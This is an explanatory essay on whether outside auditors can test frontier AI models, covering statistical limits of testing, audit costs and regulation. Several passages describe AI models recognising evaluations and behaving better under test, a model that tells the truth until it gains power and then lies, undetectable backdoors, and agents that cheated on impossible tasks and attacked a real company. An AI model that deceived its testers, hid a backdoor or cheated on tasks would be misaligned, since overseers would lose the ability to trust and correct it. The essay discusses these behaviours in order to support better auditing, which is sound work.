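# Can frontier AI models be audited? The cost and difficulty of outside testing

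## What auditing a frontier model means, and the argument that it cannot be done

In a third-party audit of a frontier AI model, a body outside the company that built it examines the company's safety claims, the model itself and the company's practices, using information that the company does not publish. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require such audits. Developers must retain an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Two months after Illinois acted, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their offices. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter on what would make such an arrangement credible.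 The law and the proposal both assume that auditors can do the job. Some critics say that nobody can, and others say that the price is too high.

### Models, tests and audits

A frontier AI model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts by training rather than by hand. The word "frontier" describes its position relative to other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for a system of audits, defines a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of capability tests. A model can therefore stop being frontier without changing. Other things equal, people understand the newest systems least, which is a reason to audit them and part of what makes auditing them hard.

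An evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers first choose tasks. In cybersecurity, they might give the model a piece of software and ask it to find and exploit a flaw. They then try to get the model to show its full ability, a process called elicitation, by refining the instructions, supplying tools such as a command line and allowing repeated attempts. A model that fails when asked plainly may succeed with the right tools, so a low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Scoring is easy when the result can be checked automatically, such as whether an exploit works, and harder when a person or a second model has to judge the answer.

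The last step in an audit is interpreting the results, and mistakes there are easy to overlook. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score supports a claim about similar problems but does not by itself show that the model reasons about mathematics as an expert does, because expert reasoning draws on abilities the problems do not test. Stanford HAI recommends that anyone reading a score ask exactly what is being claimed, what the test measured, and whether that measurement supports the claim.

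Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a third party's work, done with deep access to non-public information, that includes both evaluation and verification. Evaluation measures the properties of a model or an organisation, while verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, listed five categories of audit. Only one consists of tests on the system, and the rest cover security, deployment, the design of training, and governance. A developer whose model does well on every test could still have security too weak to stop someone stealing the weights.

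Auditors can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect the weights and the internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) describes a model whose refusals of harmful requests looked the same to an output monitor as a safe model's, so the monitor approved both. The researchers found the difference only by intervening on the internals. *Seamless Deception* (2026), a study of models that conceal what they know, also finds black-box access insufficient for a reliable audit and recommends that developers give auditors the weights. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier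 AI development?* that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents can leave them as helpless as none.

### What an audit is supposed to establish

Whether an audit is possible depends on its aim, and there are at least three candidates.

No number of good test results can prove that a system is safe, in the sense that it will cause no serious harm in any situation it meets, because a single untested situation could still be a counterexample. The UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes independent evaluations as a snapshot of capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considers the science too new for them to certify a system as safe.

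An auditor might instead try to bound a risk by arguing that a given harm is improbable enough in a given setting. The argument usually takes the form of a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as a report that argues step by step, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a procedure in which the developer names the unacceptable outcomes, breaks the claim that they will not happen into smaller claims and, optionally, assigns each a probability. To use invented numbers, suppose a harm requires both a dangerous ability (probability 1 in 10) and the failure of a safeguard (1 in 100). If the two are independent, the risk is 1 in 1,000. But if the ability is what defeats the safeguard, the risk could be as high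 as 1 in 100, so the bound depends on whether assumptions such as independence hold. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Geoffrey Irving, then research director of the British institute, wrote in August 2024 that nobody could yet build full safety cases for significantly more advanced models.

The most modest aim of an audit is to check a specific claim. A developer may state that its model refuses a certain class of request at a certain rate, or that a committee reviewed the model before staff began to use it. An auditor can find such a claim true or false without settling whether the model is safe. However, a claim can be true but trivial. Still, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists validating safety claims as one purpose of the company's work with outside testers.

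### The argument in premises

The case against feasibility is scattered over opinion pieces, testimony and the complaints of working evaluators. Put together, it looks like this:

1. A frontier model can meet far more situations than anyone could test.
2. Tests of stronger models cost more than tests of weaker ones.
3. A model, or its developer, can make test results unrepresentative of how the model behaves in use.
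4. Outside auditors are short of access, time and qualified people.
5. Developers change their models faster than auditors can finish examining them.
6. Therefore audits of frontier models are impossible (the strong conclusion), or at any rate too expensive (the weak one).

Several evaluators accept a premise of this argument but would reject its conclusion that frontier models cannot be audited. Beth Barnes, who founded the testing nonprofit METR, told TIME in 2024 that testers were playing with a tiny bit of the surface of these systems, with miles underneath, but she continued to test them.

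Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that safety testing offers at best an illusion of safety. Users can give a language model any prompt, and any experiment samples only a tiny part of what might happen. Researchers can only simulate some of the most important situations, such as a model having real control over critical infrastructure. Arvan also compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until a set moment, when the model gains power over them, and to lie from then on. Every observation before that moment fits both rules equally well, so no earlier behavioural test can show which one the model has learned.

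His argument is about aligning AI with human values, and it needs some adjustment before it applies to audits. He extends it to research on a model's internals, where it is less obviously right, because two rules that have produced the same outputs so far may have left different traces in the weights. His remedy is also awkward to cite against inspection. He wants societies to manage AI as they manage people, through policing and deterrence, but police also have limited evidence about what someone will do next, and they depend on someone finding out what has already been done.

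The plainest statement in the policy debate that audits are impossible comes from NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) called the audit requirement an "impossible compliance burden" because there were no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods, while companies would face penalties of up to $3 million. It added that nobody could measure compliance with terms as vague as "unreasonable catastrophic risk". NetChoice was describing institutions that did not exist in May 2026, which is a different argument from the one about the number of possible prompts. People can build institutions, though perhaps not by January 2028.

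Two other industry groups raised the same objection, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, while Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. The centre calls the objection weak and points out that auditors are to check whether companies comply with their own standards. That seems a fair answer to the complaint about missing standards, but it does little to address the complaint about missing auditors. Auditors will also have little to check if a company's own standards are vague.

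Some evaluators told Axios in July 2026, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now had days where they used to have weeks, and researchers often share a single rate-limited connection to the model. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said these problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Chiodo sets a strict standard for staffing, holding that an audit team cannot audit any development role for which it has no counterpart.

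On cost, Pesce (2026), in *Why Evals are Hard*, observes that the scope of testing expands as the tasks that models can attempt lengthen from minutes to months. There is at least one real bill to go with this, since METR used roughly $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of a model) on a single investigation, by the account of Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

The premise that test results are unrepresentative rests on how models may behave under testing and on companies' role in designing the tests. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) cites direct evidence that frontier models can detect that they are being evaluated, and for what purpose. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear benign in tests and behave differently in use. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) note that those who create and sell AI play a key role in designing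 its evaluations, which also serve as their marketing.

The premise about speed has support on both sides. Taylor, who heads an AI company, calls the widening gap between what systems can do and what people can check "verification asymmetry" (*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) finds that case-by-case testing rarely scales. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want more audits, accept that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

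### What each conclusion needs

The range of a model's possible behaviour does not by itself show that the model cannot be audited. The argument also needs the premise, which its defenders tend to leave unstated, that an audit succeeds only if it establishes how the model will behave in every situation. That premise makes the argument valid, but it equates auditing with proving safety. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it reports, or estimate how often a safeguard fails in ordinary use, without examining every situation.

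Unrepresentative results are a more serious problem, because they also affect audits with modest aims. An estimated failure rate is informative only if the tested cases resemble those that occur in use. If a model behaves better under test, the estimate is wrong by an unknown amount, and more tests of the same kind do not correct it. Claims that auditors check against records and interviews avoid this problem, unless the developer has falsified the records. To conclude from this that auditing is impossible, a critic would have to show that no degree of access lets an auditor detect the distortion. Apollo Research instead treats the problem as a reason to give evaluators white-box access.

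Shortages of access and staff support the conclusion that frontier models cannot be audited under present conditions, which can change. The speed at which models change would support the stronger conclusion, that they cannot be audited at all, only if everything an auditor examines changed as quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that, because audits of whole systems and of governance provide coverage that lasts longer than audits of a model, though model-level audits offer the most direct insight into dangerous capabilities.

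The weak conclusion, that audits are too expensive, rests on rising costs and needs no claim about infinite possibilities. The other practical premises support it, since scarce experts charge more and each new version of a model requires new work. But the argument gives no standard for judging when costs are too high. A sum that would ruin a nonprofit evaluator may be small for the company being audited, and small compared with the harm the audit might prevent. Anyone who argues that audits are too expensive needs to say who pays and what the money buys.

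Those who defend auditing accept that it cannot provide certainty. Brundage and colleagues say an audit should state how much confidence it supports, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, and they concede that the two highest are not yet feasible. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, accepts that all evaluations are wrong in some respect but argues that ignoring them is a separate mistake from trusting them. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly says that there is no perfect answer to how safe a model is and that evaluations are the best tool available. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups go further in a coalition letter to the Senate, demanding that audits be mandatory as well as independent. Such letters show that many informed people think credible audits are achievable,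 but they are not evidence that anyone has achieved them.

Whether audits do any good is a separate question from whether they can be done, though the two are often confused. Gabriel Alfour argues in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* that the evaluation project has ended up helping the AI companies. The Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI Capabilities* summarises him as saying that even a trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it. This objection would hold even if audits were cheap and accurate.

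Each premise needs different evidence. Mathematics and statistics can settle what a finite number of tests establishes about an unlimited range of behaviour. The premise about cost needs records of what tests of the same quality cost over several generations of models. Researchers can check whether distorted results defeat auditors by planting a known fault in a model and seeing whether another team finds it, or by repeatedly measuring how behaviour differs between testing and use. Reports of actual audits show how much outsiders can learn with the time and access they get, and whether their findings arrive before the model has changed. The history of other industries helps show whether a shortage of auditors is permanent, since financial auditing and aviation each had to train people for a new profession.

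## What logic and statistics show that testing cannot establish

A frontier model can be given more prompts than anyone could test. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible prompts of 20 tokens. A tester who had run a billion prompts a second since the beginning of the universe would have finished fewer than 10^27 of them. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^50 made sense, there would still be 10^50 to test. Many real prompts are also far longer than 20 tokens.

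Testers cannot try every possible input, but a modest number of tests can still reveal a lot about how often a model fails. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is about as precise in a country of 300 million people as in a city of one million, because the error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size. The same holds for prompts if the tester can draw them at random from the ones users will actually send, but getting such a sample is the main difficulty.

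### Rice's theorem and finite models

An auditor who cannot try every input has no general method for proving how a program behaves on all inputs by examining the program itself. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in 1953. His theorem concerns what a program does, not how its code looks. If some programs have a given behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

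*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, gives a short version of the proof that no procedure can always determine whether a program is safe. For any program that does nothing unsafe itself, we can write a second program that runs the first and then does something unsafe. The second program does the unsafe thing only if the first one eventually stops. A procedure that could always recognise unsafe programs could therefore also determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can do that.

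Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem to show that no program can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether all its outputs meet a given standard. But they note that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If its input is L bits long, a computer could in principle settle the question by checking all 2^L inputs, though this would take an impractically long time. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, likewise places deployed language models outside Rice's theorem, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. Agarwal says the result that applies to them is that verifying a neural network is NP-hard, which means that no method solves every case in a reasonable time, on the standard assumption that P differs from NP.

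This correction matters more to logicians than to auditors, who still cannot test every possible prompt. A 20-token prompt is about 332 bits long, so testing every prompt of that length would take about 2^332 checks, which is as impossible in practice as solving the halting problem.

Undecidability can return when an agent calls a model repeatedly in a loop. Melo and colleagues note that such an agent may have no guarantee of stopping, although a limit on the number of steps restores that guarantee. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that finiteness does not help in general, because no algorithm can certify a property across all finite systems, and a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of them. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the question is decidable, though intractable, for a single fixed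 system. An auditor examines one version at a time and so faces this decidable case, but must repeat the audit whenever the model changes.

CSER's more basic objection is that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have also proved that a particular operating system meets its specification. The logic seems right, but it helps less with frontier models, because engineers can write an operating system with verification in mind, whereas a model's weights come from training rather than being written by anyone.

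Agarwal concludes that no verification procedure can be all three of sound (it never certifies a bad system), complete (it never rejects a good one) and tractable (it finishes in reasonable time), though any two are possible together. An auditor who sometimes declines to give a verdict on a good model has given up completeness.

Part of the argument for the trilemma resembles Arvan's point about two rules that fit every observation so far. Agarwal imagines two systems, one that answers yes to every number above 0.04 and one that does so only above 0.06. A tester who never asks about a number in between cannot tell them apart. As with Arvan's rules, someone who can look inside the systems may still be able to see the difference.

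### The rule of three

If proof about all inputs is out of reach, an auditor can still try to bound how often a model fails. Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of prompts, and a tester draws n prompts independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at the usual 95% standard, set this chance equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms:

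n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% describes the testing procedure, meaning that a model that fails more often than 3/n would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean tests needed | Cost at an assumed $10 a run | Failures per billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
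| 1 in 100 | about 300 | $3,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | $300,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | $30 million | 1,000 |

The price is illustrative, since real costs depend heavily on task length. The last column is more troubling, because people send the most popular models billions of queries a day. A developer could spend $30 million, see no failure, and still have a model that fails a thousand times in every billion uses. That rate may be acceptable for rude answers but not for help with a biological weapon.

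*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to the test sets that developers use. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that failed once in 1,000 prompts would pass the whole set 59% of the time, and one that failed once in 10,000 would pass it 95% of the time. But Kaur notes that 299 clean results are enough for harms that occur about once in 100 prompts, and most existing test sets are larger than that.

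The rule also assumes that testers draw prompts blindly, but good testers do not. Kaur gives an invented example of a team whose attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one full attempt by this team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much, if dangerous models failed on 1 prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000. Skilled search can therefore take much less effort than counting clean results. But testers need to try the attack on a model already known to have the dangerous ability to learn the 90% figure, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports how often its attacks succeed on such a model.

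### When the tests do not resemble use

The rule of three assumes independent tests, but the prompts in a test set are rarely independent. Test developers tend to write a few templates and many paraphrases of each. If a set consists of families of 25 similar prompts, and the results within a family have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. A thousand prompts then provide about as much information as 294 independent ones.

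A difference between test prompts and real prompts is a more serious problem, because it can remove the bound altogether. If a model fails only on requests in a language the testers never used, it can pass any number of tests and still have any failure rate among speakers of that language. Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. This is limited evidence against the test sets, because their designers wanted to imitate attackers and the comparison was with ordinary users. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

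*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model that behaves differently in some context, which each test has a probability ε of reaching. It proves that if a tester runs m tests and m × ε is no more than about one, no method that relies only on the model's answers can estimate the risk reliably, even if the tester chooses each question based on earlier answers. For example, if the context turns up once in a million test prompts, 100,000 tests have roughly a 10% chance of reaching it. The paper also proves that this limit does not apply to an auditor who can probe the model's internals.

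Testing is most limited when a model can recognise a test, because its behaviour in real use then goes untested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formally proves that more tests of the same kind do not help.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The rule of three does not account for near misses, because it counts a prompt as a pass whether the model had no chance of giving a harmful answer or one chance in 50. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use near misses to predict failures at a scale they have not tested.

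For each query, the researchers estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, then convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Results from the statistics of extreme events suggest that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls roughly along a straight line, aψ + b. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n. With 1,000 test queries, they can measure how the risk grows from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%, then use the line to estimate the risk for the top 0.001%, which matters when users send 100,000 queries.

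In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. This method used a hundredth as many queries, but it did not always reduce computing by as much, because when the researchers could not read the probabilities directly, they estimated them by sampling at least 100 answers to each query.

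*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines two assumptions on which the forecasts rest. The straight line has to continue far beyond the data, and the evaluation has to contain the kinds of query that cause the worst failures in use. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion real ones would include about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on common prompts carries no information about its behaviour on these rare ones, no statistical method can forecast the rare failures from common prompts.

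They then tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The models were small by frontier standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, but a forecast that always underestimates the risk is a poor basis for a safety claim. Jones and colleagues had acknowledged that they drew the test queries and the simulated "deployment" queries from the same source, never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, and did not study attackers who adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that a test set can be very close to real use by standard statistical measures and still have worst cases that differ from the real ones by an arbitrarily large amount.

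Another way to reduce the number of tests is to make failures more common deliberately and then correct for that. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights them to match the original. With 500 samples, it can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Under the rule of three, just ruling out a probability that high takes 30,000 tests without a failure. But each estimate is for a single query, so the auditor still has to know which queries to test.

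These methods weaken the claim that rare failures are too expensive to study, but they do not replace knowledge of how people will use the model. A developer with logs of past use has that knowledge, while an outside auditor usually lacks it.

### A developer who cheats

The arguments so far have assumed a difficult model but an honest developer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines what a dishonest developer could hide. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by making a tiny change to it, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

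The construction uses digital signatures, strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered program checks each application for a hidden valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the answer the key holder wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. The bank could detect the backdoor through queries only by submitting a valid signature, which it would have to forge. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures efficiently, and much of the internet's security depends on the same kind of assumption. Under that assumption, the company can backdoor any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories), and no feasible amount of black-box testing will find an input on which the altered program differs from the original.

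This result is stronger than the argument from the number of possible prompts, because neither luck nor skill helps an auditor find the backdoor. However, the signature construction is not proven to hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues have a separate construction that alters only the random numbers used in training and remains undetectable even to someone with the full model and its training data. They prove this for two simple kinds of network, under further assumptions about hard mathematical problems, but not for the large transformers behind frontier models. The theorem also does not cover evidence from outside the model. Because somebody has to plant a backdoor, auditors can look for signs of it by interviewing staff and reading training records.

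The paper also considers defences that do not require finding the backdoor. An outside party could supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the company used them, though producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. Users could add random noise to every input, but this works only if they know roughly how large a change the backdoor needs. A 2025 paper by Goldwasser and other co-authors, cited in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), returns to the idea of removing backdoors without detecting them.

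A developer could also pass the audit honestly and then swap the model. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) study an auditor estimating how much more often a lender's model approves one group than another. The lender may change the model afterwards, as long as the new one gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate for every model the lender could switch to.

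Random sampling fails this standard. Suppose one group contains 200 people, and the auditor asks for the company's decisions on 100 of them, chosen at random. The estimated approval rate will probably be close to the truth. But the company can then change its decisions on the other 100, moving the group's real approval rate by up to 50 percentage points without contradicting anything it told the auditor. Choosing the questions carefully can help if the auditor knows what type of model the company uses and that type is simple enough. Yan and Zhang give the best possible strategy of this kind that uses no randomness, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

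*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions beats random sampling. Before an audit, the gap between two groups could be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of width 2. After an auditor has asked about 10% of each group, the company can still choose a gap from a range of width 1.8. The proof covers yes-or-no classifiers and auditors who can only ask questions, and the experiments used small models on tables of data about students, defendants and incomes. Frontier models are much more flexible than these, so there is little reason to expect them to be easier to audit.

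But the theorem assumes that the company is free to swap models after the audit, and a regulator could take that freedom away. If the company had to deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights at the time of the audit, and an inspector could later check that the model in use still matched it, the company could no longer swap models just by staying consistent with its old answers. Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators that auditors need more than black-box access.

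### Whether a model can be safe at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, raise a different difficulty, which would remain even if auditors could test every input. A phishing email written by a model may say only that a deadline is near and that the recipient should open the attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so the model could refuse to help only by refusing to write ordinary emails. Whether its answer is safe therefore depends on who is using it and for what.

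If this is right, an auditor who tests a model in isolation and declares it safe has misunderstood what kind of property safety is. Safety engineers in other fields would probably agree. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observe that engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, while work on frontier models mostly looks at the model apart from any application. A safety case for a self-driving car, for example, specifies the roads, speed limits and weather the car is meant for.

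Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also allow exceptions within misuse, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. An agent that deletes a company's files without permission is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor than a phishing email, because the agent itself commits the harmful act and no human user need intend it. Even then, how much damage the agent can do depends on the permissions the company gave it.

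They still want third parties to lead the testing, since developers have little incentive to discover misuse they cannot prevent. They want testers to examine what attackers can do with the latest models that they couldn't do before. The claim "This model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack with these tools" is about a specific model and setting, and a tester can establish it by getting the model to carry out the attack.

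### From every model to this claim

Each of the negative theorems shows that for any auditor of a certain kind, there is some model or some dishonest developer that the auditor would fail to catch. No such auditor can therefore promise to catch everything. The theorems do not establish how often auditors would fail with the models and developers that exist, and a theorem does not apply to auditors who have a kind of access that it assumes they lack.

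The access, data and computing an auditor needs also depend on the question, and researchers can measure them. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to act as auditors and varied all three. Extra queries and computing helped more than access to the internals when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups. But access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another.

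Suppose a developer claims that fewer than 1 in 100 of its model's answers to chemistry questions last month broke the company's rules. The auditor draws 299 of those answers at random from the company's logs and finds no violation. By the rule of three, that supports the claim at the 95% standard. The prompts come from real use, so differences between test sets and ordinary use do not matter. The month is over, so later changes to the model cannot affect the result. The claim does not cover the 10^100 prompts that nobody sent. The auditor still needs to know that the logs are complete and to be able to recognise a violation.

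## What evaluations cost

Checking logged answers against a company's rules is one of the cheaper kinds of audit work. If an expert spends ten minutes on each of 299 answers and charges $150 an hour, the bill is about $7,500. METR assumes this rate for skilled work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. By contrast, a rigorous two-month investigation would cost over $10 million, according to METR's October 2026 proposal for telling the public more about the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

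### Running the model

The most visible cost is running the model, and for many tests it is small. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), an academic team led from Princeton, ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks for their *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each.

Longer tasks cost more. In OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025), an agent has up to 12 hours to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper. One attempt with the company's o1 model cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20.

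The British government pays for the UK AISI's tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 a run for GPT-6.2 Astra on the institute's hardest range. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that the fastest of the 12 runs cost about $50. At the median price, all 12 would cost about $2,000.

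The objection about cost is strongest when an evaluation has to rule out rare failures. A dozen runs can show that a model is able to do something, but by the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure. At $168 each, those runs would cost about $5 million.

Prices also vary widely between models. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a range test of 100 million tokens cost the institute about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are Chinese open-weight models. The UK AISI points out that anyone can download and run open-weight models for the price of the computing, so an auditor of those two needs no credits from the developer.

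### Building tests and paying people

Building a test often costs much more than running it. According to Faisal, experts spent five months building the institute's hardest range. One expert working full time for five months works about 800 hours, which at $150 an hour is $120,000, or 60 times the price of the 12 runs. The institute had expected the range to last for some time, but two models solved it as soon as they tried it, so the institute will have to pay for a harder one.

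A harder test may need an unpublished software flaw, since a model can learn about published ones in training. One such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, as much as 300 to 600 runs at the median price, and is no longer useful for testing once it becomes public. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security, avoids planting flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that the company's FrontierCyber tests use real software and hardware, where models may have to find new flaws themselves. Testers then don't have to design a route in, but someone still has to confirm that what the model found is real.

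Building tests cheaply can cause other problems. Some tasks in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, turned out to be impossible, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones stuck on those tasks. Their cheating grew into an attack on a real company, Hugging Face.

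Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, looks cheap when many of them work for nothing. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. The company estimated that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, and it paid the winners $55,000, or about $15 per hour of everyone's work. At $150 an hour, the same effort would have cost $555,000. A public contest suits a filter that the company is willing to show to everyone, but an auditor with access to an unreleased model would have to hire people and pay them properly.

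Laboratory trials are expensive because they need many participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested 153 novices on biological work in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models and some with only the internet. Assuming each worked for 40 hours at $25 an hour, their pay would have come to $153,000, not counting supervisors, materials or the laboratory.

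Even so, the trial was small for its purpose. Only about 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core set of tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. If AI help doubled the completion rate from 6% to 12%, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, by the standard formula. That total of 700 is more than four times the number who took part, and costs would rise roughly in proportion.

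Outside evaluators must also protect what developers give them. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 thieves stole a key it used to access public models and ran up about $600,000 in credits. METR had received the credits for free, so the direct loss did not come out of its own budget. It regarded the theft and a later attempt to reach its internal data as near-misses, and increased its spending on security. An evaluator that holds unreleased models or a developer's internal records is a more attractive target and needs to spend more on security.

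### A worked example: human baselines

Testers often want to know how a model compares with a skilled person, so they pay people to attempt the same tasks. METR uses these attempts to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) drew on more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. At $150 an hour, that work would cost about $380,000.

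Tasks have since become much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. Suppose a tester wants 100 tasks of that length, with three people attempting each:

100 tasks × 3 attempts × 27 hours × $150 = $1,215,000

The bill rises in proportion to task length. The cost of running the model also rises, but from a much lower base. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable* estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not grown as the tasks have lengthened. The table applies that figure to 300 model runs at each length.

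| Length of each task | 300 human attempts | 300 model runs at 3% of human cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $45,000 | $1,350 |
| 8 hours | $360,000 | $10,800 |
| 27 hours | $1,215,000 | $36,450 |
| 200 hours | $9,000,000 | $270,000 |

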